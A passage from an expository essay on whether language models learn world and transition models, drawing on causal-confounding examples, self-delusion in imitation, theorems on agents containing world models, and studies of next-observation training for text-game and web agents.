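On this definition, a probe that finds a city's latitude or a position in Othello has not found a model of anything. That conclusion depends partly on how we define "model", and it doesn't settle whether language models also contain transition models. The job example is a useful test because people have written a lot about jobs they took and how they felt afterwards.

### What text records about actions

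Sutton's remark that the next token is what the model should say describes a chatbot's own replies well. In pretraining, however, the model has to predict everyone's words. When one person in a transcript finishes speaking, the next token begins the other person's answer, so the model is trained to predict how someone responds. Text also records many actions with their results, such as a command and the computer's output, or a recipe and comments from people who cooked it.

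Zhu adds that the same training can also teach *inverse dynamics*, inferring an action from its result. For example, a diary might say that the living room had warmed up by nine and then explain that the heating was on. Whether a given token trains behaviour, consequences or inverse dynamics depends only on what comes before it. Sutton therefore went too far in saying that language models have no prediction about what will happen next. The accuracy of their predictions is an empirical question.

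But these records describe other people's actions, and people often don't write down their reasons for acting. Most people who accept a job have some private reason to think they will like it, so their later happiness is a poor guide for someone who accepts a job without such a reason.

### A hospital record that misleads a perfect predictor

Medicine provides a version of this problem with numbers. A hospital's records list whether doctors treated each patient and whether the patient recovered, but not how ill the patient was. Half of all patients are severely ill. The doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 50% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. For 2,000 patients, that gives:

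| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Not treated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 450 | 100 | 20 |
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 900 | 810 |
| All | 1,000 | 545 | 1,000 | 830 |

Only the bottom row appears in the records. A model trained on them will learn that 54.5% of treated patients and 83% of untreated patients recover. These forecasts minimize expected loss, and they are exactly right for patients of these doctors.

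Now suppose an agent uses the same forecasts to decide whom to treat, and it can't see severity either. Since 0.83 is higher than 0.545, it treats nobody, and 55% of its patients recover. If it had treated everybody, 72.5% would have recovered. The difference between the forecast for treatment and its actual effect comes from the share of severe cases:

*p*(recovery | treated) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545

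*p*(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725

In standard causal notation, "do(treat)" means that someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what would normally have led to it. Of the patients the doctors chose to treat, 90% were severely ill, but if an agent treats everybody, only half of its patients are severely ill.

The target claim is false of this record, which accurately reports recoveries, and recoveries are events rather than opinions. Sutton's underlying worry still applies, because the model has learned *p*(*o* | *h*, *a*) perfectly but mispredicts the effect of its own action.

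Representing the state of the world doesn't necessarily help a model predict the effects of its own actions. For example, when a model reads that a doctor treated a patient, the probability that the patient is severely ill rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A model that tracks hidden causes well might represent this, and a probe could find the correct value of 0.9 in its activations. If the model itself had chosen the treatment, the correct probability would still be 0.5, and a model that moved to 0.9 would be wrong because it had applied what it learned about doctors' choices to its own.

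Real text usually contains more than this record. If the notes mention that a patient is grey and short of breath, the model can tell that the case is severe, and the forecasts of 0.5 with treatment and 0.2 without then also hold when the model itself decides whether to treat. The corpus may also include a randomized trial, in which researchers chose by lot whom to treat and so found recovery rates of about 72.5% with treatment and 55% without. A model that has read it can give the right answer. Current chatbots would probably also point out the problem if someone showed them the bottom row of the table. But the correct numbers are in the corpus only because researchers intervened and wrote down what happened.

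### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

The error can grow once a model's own actions become part of the history it predicts from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model that learns from the expert's record, but can't see where the prize is, gives each box a probability of 0.5. If the expert then opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals its location.

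When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, say box 1. The same calculation predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

Feedback doesn't always cure it. Their next example is a gambling machine with five levers, where the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that doesn't know which lever is best imitates the expert. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull like the expert's, the odds that lever 3 is best, compared with lever 1, change by a factor of

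(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2

An expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 when it is the best lever as when it isn't, and the pull is a third as likely to lose. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds that lever 3 is best, so the model becomes more confident in it after losing. If the model updated on the loss but not on its own choice, the odds would fall to a third of their earlier value.

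Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. When the model counted its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the wrong lever in two of the three runs. When it counted only the payouts, it ended up mostly on the best lever every time. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic explains the difference. The result also complicates Patel's point that models adapt within a conversation, because the model that counted its own pulls did adapt to everything that happened, but it used a rule that would have been correct for someone watching an expert.

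Ortega and colleagues argue that language models have the same problem, because a pretrained model conditions on words it has just written as if a person had written them. They imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that the menu has cheeseburgers. The customer tells it twice that the menu is tacos, and each time it agrees but gives the old answer when asked again. In human writing, someone who states what is on the menu usually knows, so the statement is good evidence of what the menu is, but a statement the model has made up is not.

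Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden facts, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information. Chatbots also receive conversations with markers that separate their own words from the user's, so they could in principle learn to discount what they wrote. Animals seem to do something similar. Ortega and colleagues cite the hypothesis that the brain sends a copy of each movement command to the sensory system, so that it doesn't mistake its own movements for outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

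Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual teaching*. The model acts, its action goes into the history, and an expert then reveals what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. In pretraining, by contrast, teacher forcing means the model never has to continue from its own choice. Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, and we can't ask every web page's author to do that. Ortega and colleagues described learning the same behavior from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

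None of this happens if the history already reveals the hidden facts. A model that can see the prize learns nothing more from which box is chosen, whoever chooses it. Othello is like this because the moves determine the board, so the best-known evidence for internal world models comes from records in which a network can't make this mistake.

### Models that ignore the action

A model may learn little about consequences if the record contains too few different actions, even when nothing is hidden. In the diaries where the heating always goes on at 18 degrees, for example, a model can ignore the action and always predict 19.

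Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, found signs of this in models that predict the next observation from the current one and a given action. These models control simulated robots and other moving objects and don't learn from text. In one task, an expert pushes a block to a target, and always moves towards the block when far from it. The researchers held the situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. In all four environments, it changed less in situations where the expert's goal left little choice of action. The researchers caution that low sensitivity to the action doesn't necessarily mean the predictions are wrong.

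They then gave the models new goals in the same environments, such as avoiding the block instead of pushing it. The physics was the same, and each position and action was familiar on its own, but the combinations were rare in the training data. Many of the models did much worse.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on probes. A model that works from images might fail because it misjudges where things are, so the researchers trained some models on the objects' true positions instead. These models planned as well as before, or better, in tasks that required only movement through open space, including avoiding the block. They consistently planned worse in tasks that required precise contact with objects, and their prediction errors there were often ten to a thousand times larger than on the original task. A perfect probe would show at most that a network has the kind of information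 these models were given, which wasn't enough for them to plan well in the contact tasks. The models are much smaller than language models and learned from far less varied data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

### What imitating good outcomes can achieve

Some recent robot systems predict a future first and then work out which action goes with it. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that this method may only copy demonstrations indirectly, although it resembles planning. If such a system fits a record of demonstrations perfectly and samples from what it has learned, it chooses each action exactly as often as a system trained to copy the demonstrator directly.

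The hospital record shows why. Overall, 68.75% of patients recover. Doctors had treated about 40% of those who recovered and 73% of those who didn't. A system that draws an outcome from the record and then an action to match will treat a patient with probability

0.6875 × 0.396 + 0.3125 × 0.728 = 0.5

The system treats half of its patients, the same share as the doctors, but it can't see severity, so it chooses them at random. Yu points out that if a demonstrator had private information, copying how often they acted may not reproduce their results.

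If the system aimed for a good outcome by always assuming that the patient will recover and choosing an action to match, it would treat only 40% of patients, because treatment is rarer among those who recovered. Ortega and colleagues had warned that planning this way fails in general, because assuming the goal also means assuming false things about the hidden facts, in this case that the patient's case is probably mild.

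| Who decides | Share of patients treated | Share who recover |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, who can see severity | 50% | 68.8% |
| A system that copies the record | 50%, at random | 63.8% |
| A system that assumes recovery and picks a matching action | 40%, at random | 61.9% |
| An agent that picks the action with the better recorded outcome | 0% | 55.0% |
| An agent that treats everyone | 100% | 72.5% |

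The agent that treats everyone does better than the doctors because treatment helps both severe and mild cases, and the doctors leave 10% of the severe cases and 90% of the mild ones untreated. Among 2,000 patients, treating everyone leads to 30 more recoveries in severe cases and 45 more in mild ones than under the doctors' approach.

Yu also proves that from some records, no learner can work out the best action, however capable it is. Suppose a demonstrator always takes action A, which gives a reward of 0.5. Nobody has tried action B, which gives 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The record is the same in both worlds, so a learner has to choose B with the same probability, *q*, in both. Compared with the best choice, it loses (1 − *q*)/2 on average in the first world and *q*/2 in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least 0.25. If the learner could try B once, it would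 know which world it is in.

A record can leave an action's effects unclear even when the action has been tried. Suppose the lift always comes when a hotel porter presses the button. The button may call the lift, or the porter may press it only after hearing the lift on its way down. The record fits both explanations. A guest who pressed the button without listening would soon find out which is right.

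These proofs support Sutton's view that an agent has to act and see what happens, at least where the record leaves the answer open. They don't show that language models are usually in this situation. Yu considers only a record of demonstrations, whereas the web also contains accounts of people who tried both A and B for many values of each, and of a guest who pressed the button. According to Yu, a record is enough when every action under consideration appears in it and nothing outside the recorded history affects both the choice of action and the outcome. Text probably comes close to meeting these conditions for predicting what a computer command does, but is much further from them for judging whether a particular person should take a particular job.

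### Must a capable agent have a transition model?

The results so far concern what a learner can get from a record. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead ask what an agent must have learned if it succeeds. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, and distinguish this from work on Othello and on maps of place names, which uses the term for representations of state alone.

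The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals can have several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of steps is the goal's *depth*, *n*. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot having to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, it succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent.

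Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth *n*, anyone can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone. If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.8 and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.20 if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.06 if it can handle depth 101.

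For example, an agent might have a switch that works 80% of the time. Before trying it ten times, the agent has to pull either a red lever, which commits it to at most *k* successes, or a blue one, which commits it to more than *k*. When *k* is 7, a good agent pulls the blue lever, because the probability of more than seven successes is 0.68. When *k* is 8, it pulls the red one, because the probability of eight or fewer is 0.62. An observer who sees where the agent changes levers can infer that the switch works about 80% of the time. The agent could not make these choices well without having that information in some form.

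The proof doesn't need probes or any other access to the network, and it applies however the agent was built or trained, but its assumptions are demanding. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other and see the state completely. The last condition excludes the hospital with unrecorded severity. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partial observability and proves that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model of their environment.

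The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every agent has learned an accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract them from its choices. More capable agents can also fail to learn about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.016, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

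In the experiment, an agent learned from random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the transition probabilities estimated from its choices still had a low average error. The error fell as the agent became able to handle deeper goals. This result is relevant to language models because they also fail unevenly, though a world with 20 states is much simpler than the ones they work in.

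The theorem gives Sutton's critics a better argument than probes do, because it concerns what he says language models lack. If an agent built on a language model can reliably reach long, varied goals in some software environment, it very probably contains a usable transition model of that environment. Sutton could accept this and ask where the agent got its competence. By Yu's argument, it can't have come from a record that doesn't settle the effects of the agent's actions. Either people had already tried the alternatives and written down what happened, or the agent found out by trying them during later training. Competence in software is also weak evidence of competence in medicine, where doctors' reasons often go unrecorded and an agent can't freely try treatments on patients.

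## How well do language models predict what will happen?

Richens and colleagues infer a transition model from an agent's success. A more direct test is to ask a language model for a prediction, wait for the event or carry out the action, and compare the prediction with the result. Some tests cover events the model can't influence, and others cover the results of actions in a game or on a computer. A model could do well on one kind and badly on the other, because predicting events it can't influence doesn't require knowing the effects of its own actions.

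### Events after the training cutoff

A forecasting test might ask on 1 October whether a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of the year. The model gives a probability *p*, and in January researchers compute its *Brier score*:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the question is whether a central bank will cut rates, the outcome is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the cut happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

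The questions have to concern events after the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends, because otherwise the answers may be in that data. Suppose the events to which a model gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Its expected score on them is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If the answers to a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it scores about zero on those, its average falls to 0.17, although it is no better at forecasting. A search tool can leak answers in the same way if it returns articles from after the forecast date. It is safest to collect the forecasts before anybody knows the answers.

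ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have an exceptional forecasting record. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best models were more accurate than the public but less accurate than the superforecasters, and that the gap was narrowing. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments between forecasting bots and professional forecasters, and the professionals had a clear lead in mid-2025. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these results are better read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

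A model that forecasts less accurately than a superforecaster can still predict events. The bank's decision determines the score on the interest-rate question, whatever anyone says about it, so a good record on such questions counts against the claim that language models can only predict speech. But a model could also do well by giving whatever probability economists would give, because where informed people forecast well, predicting their forecasts earns nearly the same score as predicting the events. Even beating most individual forecasters doesn't rule this out, because the average of many people's forecasts usually beats most of the individual ones. Consistently beating the best combined human forecast would be much stronger evidence that a model predicts the events themselves.

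### Predicting the next state of a game

Researchers usually use text games to test whether a model can predict the result of an action, because a program can return the true result every time. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) used 31 small games about everyday science, such as getting a bath to the right temperature. GPT-4, then the leading model, received a list of every object and its properties, an action, and in most conditions the rules of the game, and had to write out the new state.

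The researchers separated an action's direct effect from the changes that then happen in the environment. If someone turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the cup underneath then fills. On steps where something changed, GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct effects correctly and at most 49.7% of the changes that followed. When GPT-4 wasn't given the rules, the figures fell to 70.8% and 24.4%. So it predicted direct effects fairly well, even without the rules, but predicted the changes that followed poorly.

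GPT-4's best accuracy at predicting the full result of a step that changed something was 59.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that errors accumulate, so the chance of getting ten such steps right in a row would be 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The mistakes clustered in properties that need arithmetic or some knowledge of science, such as temperature, so GPT-4 would often have got a case like the room with the thermometer wrong. Four of the researchers scored 80% on a sample where GPT-4 scored about 50%, although the sample came from the games where GPT-4 did worst.

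These results describe a 2023 model that had not been trained on the task. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a model on the same games, rewarding it only when it predicted the next state correctly. Compared with ordinary training on examples, this improved accuracy by 34.7% on steps where nothing changed and by 8.9% on steps where something did.

### Training on the next observation

Ordinary training on examples works here in nearly the same way as pretraining. Researchers record an agent's actions and the environment's replies, and then minimize

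loss = −log *p*(*o* | *h*, *a*)

with *h*, *a* and *o* standing for history, action and observation as before. The loss covers only the tokens of *o*, so the model has to learn what follows an action without also learning to copy whoever chose it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how much this training helps. They recorded GPT-4o playing 40,000 times in each of three text games, ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and TextWorld (generated text adventures), and 70,000 times in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They then trained two small models on these records, Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 billion weights, and another with 8 billion. The table gives the share of next observations that each model predicted exactly.

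| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, three examples in the prompt | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples in the prompt | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

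Much of what the untrained models lacked was probably knowledge of how the game phrases its replies. An exact match requires the model to use the game's wording, which three examples can show it, though they can't teach it much physics. So the scores without examples are a poor guide to whether GPT-5 knows what happens when someone opens a drawer.

The scores near 100% came from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where the model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of closed drawers. The text therefore determined nearly everything that followed, as the moves in Othello determine the board. In WebShop, the model had no list of the shop's products, so it often had to guess what a search would return, and it did considerably worse.

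A model can predict individual steps correctly and still fail to keep its simulated world consistent. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes the file report.txt. The computer prints nothing, so a model that predicts an empty reply is correct. But if the agent tries to open the file twenty turns later, the model's prediction has to reflect the deletion.

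Li and colleagues tested this by having seven agents, most of them different from the one that produced the training data, act in simulated environments, then replaying their actions in the real environments. With Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator, the replayed actions succeeded about 96% as often as the agents did when they acted directly in the real ALFWorld. The ratio was 91% in ScienceWorld and 92% in TextWorld, but only 67% in WebShop. So in small worlds with fixed rules, a language model can track the consequences of another agent's actions over many steps. This is fairly direct evidence of a transition model, though of a world that a programmer wrote and that the model had encountered tens of thousands of times in training.

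### What the history doesn't determine

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld opens a microwave, and the game outputs text describing the microwave as open and containing an egg. If the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to "open" and 0.10 to "egg", the losses on those tokens are 0.02 and 2.30. Nearly all of the loss comes from "egg", which nobody could have predicted.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 48,000 steps from ALFWorld and tested it on steps it hadn't seen. The model predicted the observation exactly 99.7% of the time when it followed from what the agent had already seen, and 26% of the time when it revealed new objects.

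The first figure concerns states implied by the text and the rules for changing them. The second concerns the world, at least in the sense that the answer depends on something outside the history. A model can still learn that microwaves often contain food, and 26% is far better than chance, but to do much better it would have to observe what is inside the particular microwave.

These unpredictable tokens also interfere with training. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, point out that this loss produces the largest gradients on tokens that no model could learn to predict, such as product codes in a shop. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 when *p* is 0.01. They replace the loss with 1 − *p*, whose gradient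 has size *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.01 for the same token. When *p* is 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 under the usual loss and 0.25 under the new one, so the model still learns from tokens it has some chance of predicting.

Another remedy is to let the model check the real system before it predicts. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work with a company's live records, where trying out an action could delete something. Its simulator sends read-only requests to the real system, then predicts the action's result. Agents rehearsed several attempts in the simulator and then chose one. Their task completion rate was 40 percentage points higher, on average across three benchmarks, than that of agents whose simulator predicted from a single prompt. It was 12 points higher than that of agents using a simulator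 trained on next observations.

Li, Inan and colleagues explain the advantage with a proof about chains of lookups. Suppose a customer's record names an account, the account names a policy, and the policy names the exception that decides what happens, with ten possibilities at each step. A simulator that reads one item at a time needs at most four reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance needs at least 800 to get ten bits of information right 90% of the time. The simulator in this example may have learned how the company's rules work, but it lacks the current state, which training on old records would not supply.

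### Records of the model's own actions

Most of these models learned from records of another agent's behaviour, so they could miss the effects of actions that agent never took, as in the diaries where the heating always goes on at 18 degrees. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect such missing effects, starting from an expert's demonstrations. At each step the model proposes several actions other than the expert's, the environment carries them out, and the researchers record the results. An agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and receive an error message that no expert's record contains.

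The model then trains to predict these results, and after that to copy the expert. Zhang and colleagues report that this method beat copying alone in all eight environments they tried, none of which provided rewards, and that it did as well or better with half the expert data or less. When the model trains to predict results, the next token is the environment's response to the model's action, which is almost word for word what Sutton said was missing, and the weights change when the prediction is wrong. So the feedback claim is false for this stage of training, although the weights stop changing when training ends.

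*Qwen-AgentWorld* applies next-observation training on a much larger scale, with more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web browsers and Android phones. The model first trains on the raw records, then learns to reason explicitly about what the environment will do, and finally receives rewards for predictions that fit the real response.

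To test their model, the Qwen team recorded five leading models working on nine established benchmarks and had a judge compare each prediction with what the environment actually returned. They report that their model did better than existing frontier models, and they describe the test as entirely out of distribution, which seems a little strong. The tasks and agents were new, but terminals, for example, are one of the seven kinds of environment in the training data. The test is a good way to check whether the model can predict the result of a new command, but a weak way to check whether it could predict a kind of environment that was not in its training data.

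The team also trained agents inside the simulator and reported larger gains than from training in real environments alone. This is useful, but it complicates the question of ground truth, because the agents' corrections come from another language model's predictions, which are only as good as that model's record of real computers.

### Better predictions without better actions

All this work assumes that agents that predict better will also act better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this assumption by giving a model the wrong answers. They used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld. For each step, the model wrote eight predictions of the next observation, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Training never rewarded the model for completing a chore.

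Che and colleagues compared four models. One was untrained, and the other three differed only in their training reward. The first of these received a reward of 1 when its prediction was similar enough to the true next observation, and 0 otherwise. The second was rewarded in the same way, but the researchers had shuffled the observations, so it had to match a real reply to some other action in some other game. The third received rewards decided by coin toss. The researchers then tested each model's predictions on 1,200 new steps and had it attempt each of a set of household tasks 64 times.

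| Reward during training | Predictions judged correct | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Steps with no valid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| Matching the true next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Matching a mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |

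Training on correct observations more than tripled the success rate, but a before-and-after comparison is not enough to attribute this gain to a better model of the world. A model trained on mismatched observations gained nearly 90% as much, even though its predictions became much worse than the untrained model's, and coin flips produced nearly three-quarters of the gain.

The models had learned different things. Che and colleagues compared how strongly each model favoured the true next observation over a false one at 710 points in the games. On average, the odds favouring the true observation were nearly 10,000 times higher for the model trained on true observations than for the one trained on mismatched ones. Yet after reasoning about what to do, the two models chose similar actions. In one game the third model wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, considered the stove,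 then used the microwave anyway and completed the task.

The last column of the table suggests that the trained models did better partly because they repeated themselves less. The untrained model failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps and spent about a quarter of its time repeating itself. All three kinds of training cut the repetition to under 4% of steps. The trained models also compared alternative actions more often before choosing. An agent that stops repeating itself will finish more chores even if it has learned nothing about how household objects work. It is less clear why random rewards should have this effect, though Che and colleagues cite similar findings for training on reasoning problems.

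Some of their other results show less benefit from training on true observations. ALFWorld normally supplies a list of permitted actions. When the researchers removed it, the model trained on true observations succeeded on only 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for the model trained on mismatched observations and 14.3% for the one trained on coin flips. In ScienceWorld, training on true observations raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 72%, but single-attempt success rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%, and the coin-flip model solved more tasks over 64 attempts. When a teacher model supplied the corrections instead of a reward, true and mismatched observations again gave similar success rates in ALFWorld, 29.3% and 26.7%.

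The reward did affect how often the models succeeded. When Che and colleagues shuffled the scores among the eight predictions for each step, the success rate fell from 37.3% to 28.4% for the model trained on the truth and from 34.6% to 31.7% for the mismatched model. Shuffling also made the mismatched model's predictions much more accurate, so a model again predicted better but acted worse.

This is a serious problem for any study that trains an agent to predict and reports only that it acts better, but it doesn't show that knowing the effects of actions is useless. The model was small and so weak at the start that almost any practice could help. A stronger agent that rarely repeats itself would gain less from coin flips. The gap of under three points between true and mismatched observations is also hard to interpret, because results vary a lot between training runs. In Gao and colleagues'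 experiments, three runs of one method ended with success rates between 52% and 70% on ALFWorld.

### When predictions do help

Other studies add next-observation prediction to training that already rewards an agent for completing its task. This comparison is fairer in one way, because the agent trained without prediction has also had a great deal of practice. Lu and colleagues' method, PaW, trains one model on both at once. Gao and colleagues later reran PaW on a different model, alongside a method of their own.

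| Study and method | Model size | Environment | Success with reward training alone | Success with prediction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, PaW | 1.5 billion weights | ALFWorld | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| Lu and colleagues, PaW | 7 billion | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, PaW | 1.5 billion | WebShop | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, PaW | 7 billion | WebShop | 66.5% | 70.5% |
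| Gao and colleagues, rerun of PaW | 4 billion | ALFWorld | 63.5% | 85.4% |
| Gao and colleagues, rerun of PaW | 4 billion | ScienceWorld | 39.3% | 35.6% |
| Gao and colleagues, own method | 4 billion | ALFWorld | 63.5% | 87.5% |
| Gao and colleagues, own method | 4 billion | ScienceWorld | 39.3% | 52.9% |

Lu and colleagues' gains are smaller for the larger model, and with a stronger form of reward training the 7-billion-weight model gained only one point on ALFWorld. In the rerun, PaW helped a great deal in the easier environment and not at all in the harder one, though each result comes from a single run. All these models are much smaller than current commercial ones, so the results are weak evidence of how much a frontier model would benefit. They also don't settle Che and colleagues' question, because extra training on any text from the game might have had some of the same effect.

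Gao and colleagues' method comes closer to answering it, because it uses the predictions to train an agent. At each step the agent proposes four actions, and a separate model predicts the observation that would follow each one. A *critic*, a network trained to estimate the agent's chance of eventually succeeding, then scores the predicted situations, and the agent learns to prefer the action with the best score. After training, the agent acts without the prediction model or the critic.

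They first tested the idea on a partly trained agent in ALFWorld, which carried out whichever of its four proposed actions the critic preferred. With a majority vote and no critic, the agent succeeded 56.9% of the time. When the critic scored predictions from a model with no training on the game, success rose to 61.7%. Predictions from a trained model raised it to 66.4%, and the true next observations raised it to 70.4%. In this test, each improvement in the predictions led to better actions, with the agent unchanged.

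Gao and colleagues also ran a control similar to Che and colleagues'. They updated the agent on 8,042 decisions, labelling the best action in each either by the critic's scores for the predicted results or by majority vote, with the same amount of training in both cases. The labels based on predicted results raised success from 57.1% to 65.3%, while the majority-vote labels left it almost unchanged at 56.9%.

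The two sets of findings are compatible. Che and colleagues trained a model to describe what an action does and hoped this would influence its choices, whereas Gao and colleagues compared actions by their predicted results and chose between them. In Gao and colleagues' method, the predictions affect the choice through a critic, which learned which situations are promising from whether the agent's real attempts succeeded.

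## Does training on outcomes supply the missing ground truth?

Commercial language models, like Gao and colleagues' critic, now learn from success and failure, on tasks whose results a program can check. This matters for the claims about feedback and goals, which researchers can't answer by probing a pretrained model.

### From an attempt to new weights

Suppose the task is to find the prime factors of 8633. The model writes an attempt, which may include pages of reasoning, and ends with two numbers. A *checker*, in this case a few lines of code, tests whether the numbers are prime and multiply to 8633. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. The training procedure then changes the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. This is *outcome training*, a form of reinforcement learning. A common version compares several attempts at the same task:

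change in weights ∝ average of (*r* − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(attempt)

Here *r* is an attempt's reward, *r̄* is the average reward of the group, and ∇ log *p*(attempt) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. If a right attempt gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and one attempt in four is right, then *r̄* is 0.25. The direction for the right attempt is multiplied by 0.75 and the directions for the wrong ones by −0.25, so the right attempt becomes more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The update doesn't use a correct answer written by somebody else.

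If a web page had given the factors as 79 and 97, pretraining would have favoured 79, but the checker would reject it.

The feedback claim is false of training on outcomes, because the results of the model's outputs change its weights. The goal claim also looks much weaker, because the reward defines a right output. Sutton can't easily object that a developer chose the reward, since he accepts checkmate as a goal and somebody chose that too. But the weights usually stop changing at release, and someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job doesn't supply a way to score the answer.

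### What a prior has to be about

Sutton objected to calling pretraining a prior because "to be a prior for something, there has to be a real thing." But he told Patel in the same answer that reinforcement learning does define the right thing to do, so there "we can have prior knowledge or knowledge provided by people" and check it against reward. On this view, the objection applies to a pretrained model by itself. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "89, 97", a probability of 0.1. Before outcome training, that number is a forecast of what text would appear on a web page. Once a checker rewards correct answers, it is also the model's chance of earning the reward, which gives the prior the "real thing" Sutton requires.

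Sutton also objects on historical grounds. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. In the interview, he granted that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad, but said that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it.

In his follow-up, Patel replied by comparing AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go starting from human games, with AlphaZero, which learned it from scratch. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman, so the human games hadn't prevented AlphaGo from succeeding. He argued that outcome training could not have worked from scratch for olympiad mathematics or writing whole applications. He therefore thinks it is a "semantic debate" whether the pretrained model is a model of the world or of humans, as long as it helps a system start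 learning from ground truth.

They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel described Arctic hunters, who learn to catch and prepare a seal by copying their elders, because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. The example seems to help Patel more, since a hunting method survives partly because it catches seals. Text also contains many methods that people kept because they worked, so copying it passes on some of the results of other people's trials.

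### Who can start from nothing?

If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, so the average is 0 and the formula leaves the weights unchanged. A learner therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. This is easy in Go, where even a game between two players who move at random ends with a winner, but very hard in language. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. So Patel seems right about proofs and programs, though for a reason that has little to do with whether the prior is a model of the world.

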